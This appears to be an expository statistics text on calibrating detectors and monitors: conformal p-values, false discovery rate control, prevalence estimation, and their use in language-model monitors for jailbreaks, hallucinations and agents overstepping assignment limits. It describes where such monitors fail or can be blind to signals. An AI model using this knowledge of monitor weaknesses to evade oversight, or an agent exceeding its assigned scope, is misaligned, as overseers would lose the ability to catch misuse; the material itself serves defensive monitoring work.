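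The expected count can also be estimated by shifting data in time. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, looked for internet networks with a hidden dependence on the same cables. Their rule fired if two groups of networks both withdrew unusually many routes in the same minute after a cable was damaged. When they shifted one group's record in time, the rule fired in 44.4 percent of trials, so about 5 of the 12 pairs they monitored should have triggered it by chance. None did, and they dropped the rule.

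### A shift in traffic can imitate an excess

A change in traffic can produce excess alerts even if no message is harmful. Switching from WildChat to another collection of chats at least doubled the alert rate. With 10,000 reference cases and 10,000 new ones, that is at least 100 excess alerts, or about seven standard deviations. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) points out that testing for a contaminating signal without any samples of it reduces to testing whether two datasets have the same distribution.

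A shift can also hide a signal. If the false positive rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent and 0.5 percent of cases are harmful, a detector with 95 percent recall produces an alert rate of 0.97 percent, close to the 1 percent expected when no cases are harmful. An operator can get a more realistic error estimate by scoring several reviewed, harmless batches from different weeks and measuring how much their alert rates vary. If the rates vary by half a percentage point, an excess of half a point is not evidence of misuse, however large N and m are.

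### Corrected counts in recent monitoring work

The Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence is the excess divided by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. Researchers now use it to correct the results of automated scanners and language models used as judges. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a scanner flagged 26.1 percent of skills (add-on packages for AI agents) as vulnerable. In a validation set of 200 skills, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. The corrected estimate is 26.5 percent, almost unchanged because the missed skills and the false flags nearly cancel out.

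When violations are rare, false positives and missed violations don't cancel out. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a platform on which 0.1 percent of content breaks the rules. A labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a recall of 90 percent would overstate the prevalence by 90 percent, and about half of its flags would be false. Correcting for the labeller's error rates removes this bias exactly if both rates are known. But if the labeller makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content, error rates from a convenient validation set will give the wrong correction.

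The formula also fails when a monitor raises no alerts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model judge that reported no defects in one batch of conversations with agents that handle transactions. With an alert rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true prevalence is.

Negative estimates are common when the signal is rare or absent, and analysts often replace them with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when its classifier calls fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs of review comments similar, 3.2 percent being the classifier's false positive rate. This is sensible for reporting one estimate, but over many batches without a signal the average will be above zero, because the rule removes the errors below zero and keeps those above. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment,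 is more cautious. Its judge flags too many violations, but the paper uses the corrected rate only to check the main result.

### Conformal p-values

The excess test gives one verdict on a whole batch and leaves the threshold where it was. An alternative is to let the batch's own evidence determine the threshold, in such a way that a batch without a signal usually produces no alerts at all. The first step is to give each case a conformal p-value:

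p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the case's score) / (1 + m)

The formula has the same form as the one for a permutation test's p-value, with reference cases in place of shuffled labels. If a case outscores all but 4 of 1,000 reference cases, its p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. The smallest possible value is 1/1,001.

Suppose a new case has no signal and comes from the same source as the reference cases, and the detector was trained on other data. The chance of a p-value of t or less is then at most t, by the same reasoning as for a permutation test. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

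By themselves, these p-values amount to a percentile threshold. With 1,000 reference cases, flagging every p-value of 0.01 or less means flagging every case that scores above the 10th-highest reference case. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to language models that classify phishing messages, and acknowledges that it doesn't improve the order of the scores or separate tied ones. The method only selects a cutoff with a low false positive rate.

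### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of flags that are false. Their procedure takes a level q, such as 10 percent, and works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the N cases.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with q × k / N.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than this limit.
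5. Flag the k cases with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

With ten cases and a level of 10 percent, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags three cases. The second p-value is above its limit of 0.02, but the third is below its limit of 0.03, and step 5 flags every case up to the third.

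The limits come from the same expected count as the excess test. If the cutoff is a p-value of t, harmless cases should produce at most about N × t flags. When the procedure flags k cases, the estimated share of false flags is N × t / k. The procedure chooses the loosest cutoff that keeps this share at or below q. It flags many cases when there are many more small p-values than expected, and none otherwise.

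The false discovery rate that the procedure limits is an average over batches, and a batch with no flags counts as 0. If no case has a signal, every flag is false. A batch then counts as 1 if the procedure flags anything and 0 otherwise, so

false discovery rate = probability of flagging anything ≤ q.

At a level of 10 percent, at least 90 percent of batches without a signal should therefore produce no flags.

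The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same reference set. If the scores in that set are low, every new case gets a smaller p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee still holds despite this dependence, provided the harmless cases are independent of each other and of the reference set. The false discovery rate is then at most q times the share of cases without a signal.

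Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers, is less robust. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new cases as reference cases, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent gives a false alarm about 20.5 percent of the time. By the same formula, the rate is about 31 percent with 10,000 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. As in the excess test, this happens because a small reference set makes all the new cases look unusual together. Adjusting the test's critical value can correct the error rate.

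### What it costs to stay silent

A small reference set can leave the procedure unable to flag a few strong cases. No p-value can be below 1/(m + 1), so the k-th limit, q × k / N, has to reach that value before the procedure can flag anything. This requires

k ≥ N / (q × (m + 1)).

With 10,000 new cases, 1,000 reference cases and a level of 10 percent, k must be at least 100. If 50 frauds outscore every reference case and about 10 harmless cases do so by chance, the procedure flags none of them. If 100 cases outscore every reference case, it flags all 100. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, note that the minimum applies to the number of flags, and not every flagged case needs the smallest p-value. For example, 200 cases qualify if each is outscored by at most one reference case.

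In this example, the procedure is much stricter than its 10 percent level suggests. In a batch without a signal, the chance that 100 new cases outscore every reference case is about 1 in 14,000. Increasing the reference set to 10,000 cases lowers the minimum from 100 flags to 10, and increasing it to 100,000 lowers the minimum to one.

Deng and Fu studied whether randomness can replace some of this data. Their method replaces each p-value with a random value between it and the next smaller possible p-value. This preserves the guarantee if each case gets its own independent random number. Giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores can break the guarantee. In simulations with 19 reference cases and 1,000 new ones, half of them with a signal, this version had false discovery rates of 31 and 36 percent at a nominal level of 5 percent.

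The valid version kept the rate near 2.5 percent, but it flagged any cases in only 31 to 43 percent of runs and found fewer than two of the 500 real signals on average. Without randomisation, the procedure could have flagged any cases only if all 1,000 outscored the reference set. Deng and Fu conclude that randomising is generally no substitute for a larger reference set.

The guarantee also holds only on average. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which every case has the same p-value and none has a signal. The procedure then usually flags nothing, but a share q of the time it flags every case. An operator who sees thousands of flags can't conclude from the guarantee that 90 percent of them are real. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) seeks bounds on the share of false flags in the actual list, instead of on the average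 share over many lists.

Averaging over reference sets is also a problem for a company that has only one. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen proportion of reference sets, such as 90 percent. With 1,000 reference cases, one version raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the procedure in the example above would need at least 460 flags instead of 100.

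### Storey's estimate of the share without a signal

Because the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of cases without a signal, the procedure is stricter than necessary when signals are common. If half the cases have one, a level of 10 percent keeps the rate to 5 percent. Storey's method estimates the signal-free share from the large p-values:

estimated share without a signal = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (N × (1 − λ))

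Here λ is a number the analyst chooses, such as 0.5. Harmless cases have evenly spread p-values, so about half of those p-values should be above 0.5, while cases with a clear signal should rarely have p-values that high. If 3,000 of 10,000 p-values are above 0.5, about 6,000 cases are probably harmless. The analyst then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q divided by the estimated harmless share. If q is 10 percent, that is 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7 percent. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for conformal p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(m + 1).

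Storey's method helps little when signals are rare. If 99% of cases are harmless, dividing the level by 0.99 barely changes it, and the estimate of that share is too imprecise to distinguish 0.99 from 1. With 10,000 new cases and λ at 0.5, its standard error is about 1 percentage point if the distribution of harmless scores is known exactly, and about 3.3 points with 1,000 reference cases. The estimate also counts a case as harmless when the detector misses its signal, so if the score carries no information about the signal, the estimate is close to 1 however common the signal is.

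### Why the scores do not determine the prevalence

More data would not solve that last problem. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show that even someone who knew the exact distributions of harmless cases and of the mixed traffic could not determine the prevalence without further assumptions. Call the distribution of harmless scores H, the distribution of scores with the signal S, and the prevalence π. The mixed scores then have the distribution

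π × S + (1 − π) × H.

Now suppose that a further share γ of all cases have the signal but score just like harmless ones. The prevalence is then π + γ, and the scores with the signal are a mixture of S and H. The overall distribution is unchanged:

(π × S + γ × H) + (1 − π − γ) × H = π × S + (1 − π) × H.

For example, a bank might find that 1 percent of payments have scores that harmless payments never have. The same scores could arise if 1 percent of payments are fraudulent and the detector catches them all, or if 10 percent are fraudulent and nine in ten of those score like harmless payments.

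What the scores can show is the smallest prevalence that explains the difference between the two distributions. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, give a formula for it when the scores are continuous:

smallest prevalence = true prevalence × (1 − r)

The number r is the lowest value, over all possible scores, of a score's frequency among cases with the signal divided by its frequency among harmless cases. If some scores occur only in harmless cases, r is zero and the smallest prevalence equals the true prevalence. If every score is at least 0.4 times as common among cases with the signal as among harmless cases, and the true prevalence is 5 percent, the smallest prevalence is 3 percent or less. For a useless score, r is 1 and the smallest prevalence is zero.

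This gives the excess test a version that doesn't require knowing recall. Since recall can't exceed 1, Blanchard and colleagues obtain

prevalence ≥ (alert rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate).

If 3 percent of cases trigger alerts and the known false positive rate is 1 percent, at least 2 percent of cases have the signal, before allowing for sampling error and assuming that harmless traffic has not shifted. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper limit on this share can hold for every distribution of continuous scores. An analyst may therefore be able to show that a batch contains some cases with the signal, but cannot show from the scores alone that it contains none. To estimate the prevalence, the analyst has to measure recall on known or injected signals and assume that the real ones resemble them.

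Without a clean reference set, the assumptions have to be stronger still, as in the clustering method by Perini and colleagues.

### Guaranteeing recall with a limit on prevalence

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use an assumption about prevalence to guarantee recall. Their example is a classifier that identifies insects in water samples and may encounter species missing from its training data, which they call aliens. They assume a clean dataset, a mixed dataset that contains some aliens, and a known upper limit on the share of aliens. The method then has three steps:

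1. Score both datasets with an anomaly detector.
2. Estimate the share of aliens that score below each possible cutoff:

   share of aliens below = (share of mixed cases below − (1 − π) × share of clean cases below) / π

3. Choose the highest cutoff that leaves at most 5 percent of aliens below it, for a target recall of 95 percent.

Setting the assumed prevalence, π, too high still protects recall if the mixed data tend to score at least as high as the clean data, but it lowers the cutoff and causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated the prevalence by 0.2 to 1 percentage point in tests on six datasets, recall rose by 1 to 5 points and the false positive rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

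The guarantee also requires far more data when aliens are rare. Under the formula from Liu and colleagues, when the method aims for 95 percent recall, guaranteeing 90 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 315,000 cases in each dataset if 10 percent of the mixed cases are aliens, and about 35 million if 1 percent are. They found that the method often needs less data in practice.

This rule fixes recall instead of the alert rate, so it also raises alerts when there are no aliens. If the mixed data contain no aliens, the two datasets have the same distribution, and the formula in step 2 returns the distribution of clean scores. With enough data, the rule then flags about 95 percent of harmless cases. It does the same with a useless score, which can reach 95 percent recall only by flagging 95 percent of all cases. Liu and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't suit adversarial settings,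 because it assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data.

### Conformal methods in monitors for language models

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a full batch of p-values before it flags anything, so it suits a daily review better than a monitor that must block requests immediately. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) studies a version that tests cases one at a time as they arrive and sets a cutoff for each. It also argues that a reference set fixed in advance limits the usual conformal methods when data keep arriving.

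The tests can also cover several scores for a single answer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) computes a conformal p-value for each score, then applies a form of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values to decide whether a language model made the answer up. If the reference set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays below the chosen level with high probability.

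Some researchers use more than one reference set so that a familiar change in traffic doesn't count as a signal. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors a stream of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules, for attacks from a previously unseen source. It computes p-values separately against each known source, and its null hypothesis is that the stream comes from one of them. A switch between two known sources is therefore consistent with the null. However, the method has less power when a new source resembles a known one, because detection depends on how much the new source differs from the closest known one.

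*Conf-Guard* (2026) applies conformal methods to jailbreaks that develop over several turns of a conversation. Its tests found no violations of its guarantee, but a rule that halts each conversation immediately with a fixed probability, regardless of content, could satisfy the same guarantee. The paper therefore also compares how often different rules halt conversations by mistake, and its proposed scores consistently do better than a naive stopping rule.
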